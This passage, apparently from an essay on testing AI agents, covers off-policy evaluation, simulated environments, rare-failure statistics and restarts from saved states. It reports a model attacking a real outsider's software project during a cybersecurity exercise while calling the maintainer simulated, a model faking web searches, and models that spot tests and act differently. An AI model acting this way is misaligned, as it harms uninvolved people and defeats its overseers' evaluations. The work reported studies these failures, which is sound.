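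They also show that the weight for a state and action equals the average of the whole-run weights over all the histories that lead there. This averaging can reduce the variance. But a language-model agent's state includes the whole history, so only one history leads to each state and there is nothing to average. Developers could describe the state more briefly, for example by the current contents of the files, so that many histories lead to the same description. This is valid only if the agent's later behaviour doesn't depend on anything the description leaves out. The running-sum experiment, where mistakes planted in the history made later answers less accurate, suggests that the agent's behaviour often does depend on such details.

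### A new history is not always a new problem

A strong objection to this whole argument is that a test set only has to include every important kind of situation, because a model that generalises well doesn't need to be tested in each state. The program that sorts photographs of moles never sees the same photograph twice, yet a test on 1,000 photographs predicts its error rate well. Nobody tests a calculator on every pair of numbers. Similarly, an agent that understands a program can repair it whichever file it read first, so most of the 10^30 histories differ only in ways that don't matter.

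The ratio C, used earlier to compare how often a learner and an expert visit each state, makes this objection precise. Developers can sort states into kinds and let C be the largest ratio between how often a kind occurs in use and how often it occurs in the test. If the agent's error rate is the same for all states of one kind, its error rate in use is at most C times its error rate on the test. With C = 2, an agent that errs in 1% of test cases errs in at most 2% of cases in use. If every history is its own kind, C is so large that the limit is useless, but C may be close to 1 if a few hundred kinds are enough to keep the error rate constant within each. The disagreement is therefore about how coarsely developers can sort states before the error rate starts to vary within a kind.

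The best evidence for the objection comes from chat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested new OpenAI models on logged conversations between users and an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The earlier model had written all the previous replies, so the new model was responding to histories it had not produced. Across three releases, the forecast rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale.

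Williams and colleagues measured how much the earlier model's histories distorted the forecast by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from its own deployment with its replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's. In the worst of the 20 categories, the rates differed by a factor of only about 2.5. Even public conversations that users had with the much older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 gave forecasts that were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. Differences between the test software and the real service distorted the forecast more. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which was forecast to happen 1.7 times per 100,000 turns but happened 35.2 times.

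These results show that off-policy histories can be good enough for chat, but the results are less informative about agents. The user writes part of every conversation, and each test covers only one reply, so the new model's choices cannot accumulate. The releases may also have been too similar to test the method rigorously. Overall, a forecast that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate as the simulation, although the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

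An agent can also generalise well in most states but poorly in others. For example, a test set drawn from KataGo's games against itself would probably not have revealed its weakness with circular groups.

### What closed-loop tests can miss

A closed-loop test draws its states directly from d_π, so it needs no weights and no assumption about which histories are alike. Situations appear in the test as often as the agent reaches them, so rare ones seldom appear.

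If an agent fails with probability p in each run, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000, this equals 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 1,000 runs without a failure is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million runs. This upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that failures occur in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Williams and colleagues face the same problem with failures that occur once in ten million conversations, because a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

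They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the bias. This is importance weighting again, but each conversation gets a single weight, so the weights don't multiply over a hundred steps. The method can find only failures that some logged conversation would provoke. If a new model can do things earlier models couldn't, the old log may not contain any situation where its new failures would occur.

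Tests are also usually shorter than the tasks agents do in use. If earlier errors make later ones more likely, only longer runs can show by how much. Run length also affects measured ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says in its summary of its own work, *More compute, more capability*, that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes which tasks it can solve.

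The test environment may also react differently from the real one. Real customers can learn that a shop agent gives in to requests for discounts, but simulated customers might not, and a simulated driver may leave a gap that a real one would close. Running the agent for longer against the same simulated customers doesn't remove this difference.

### Another model plays the environment

For language-model agents, researchers often have a second model simulate the environment. It reads each of the agent's commands and writes a plausible output. The commands never run, so the agent can't damage anything. The outputs have to be consistent with a large amount of information outside the conversation, such as the files in a codebase.

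Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 logged coding runs by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the codebase as it was at the time, a database of earlier commands and outputs, and read-only access to network services. Another model then judged which continuations were real and which were simulated. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of cases. When it had all of them, the judge did so in 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

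The simulator can repeat a recorded output from the original run when the agent gives the same command. Williams and colleagues note that this is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. The original run therefore helps least in the states where self-induced shift is greatest.

OpenAI now uses such tests before it releases models. For GPT-5.6, it forecast misbehaviour from ChatGPT conversations and internal use. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

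Logged use also has the advantage of not looking like a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify runs, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but at least 98.9% of the runs from each conventional test they tried. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and so reach different states than it would in real use, even if the test is closed-loop.

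### Restarting from a state the agent has reached

Developers can also save a state the agent has reached and run the agent from there many times. Suppose an agent gets into a certain kind of trouble in one run out of 1,000 and then fails in one out of ten of those cases. In 10,000 full runs, the developers can expect about one failure, which is too few to learn much from. But the same runs should contain about ten cases of trouble, and restarting the agent ten times from each case should produce about ten failures. The method works only if someone knows which states to save.

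A serious incident can identify a state that a fixed test set misses. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could solve a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. If 9 in 43 is the true rate, a test of five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing the behaviour. In the worst run, the model tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, while describing the maintainer as simulated. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

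Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted this run in a simulation without internet access:

1. They went back to the point just before a key harmful action and replaced the long history with a summary, as agents commonly do when their history gets too long.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
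3. In one set of trials, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model playing the environment.
4. In another set, they asked the model directly whether continuing would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would be harmful and against the rules. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently continued in situations where they said continuing would harm a real person. The size of this mismatch between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

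A fixed set of questions could therefore have given a reassuring result even if it had contained the right state, because the agent's answers about its next action didn't match the action it took. Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of the 25 restarted runs with all 16 additions. As the runs went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its task. The model's growing record of its own work could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

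Restarts show what an agent does in a state, but not how often it reaches it or whether it behaves similarly elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios, with another model playing the environment. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a security exercise. Mythos 5 attempted the last stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs. The models had not produced the opening summaries, so these figures don't show how often they would reach such situations on their own.

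Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, but those runs covered only 100 scenarios, three times each. If all the runs were independent, they would put its failure rate in scenarios of this kind below about 1% at 95% confidence. If the three runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the 300 runs would count as only 100 independent ones, and the limit would be about 3%. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

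The results for two other models are uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool outputs as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might act differently with real ones. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of space for its history in 153 of 200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attempted attacks more often if its runs had been longer.
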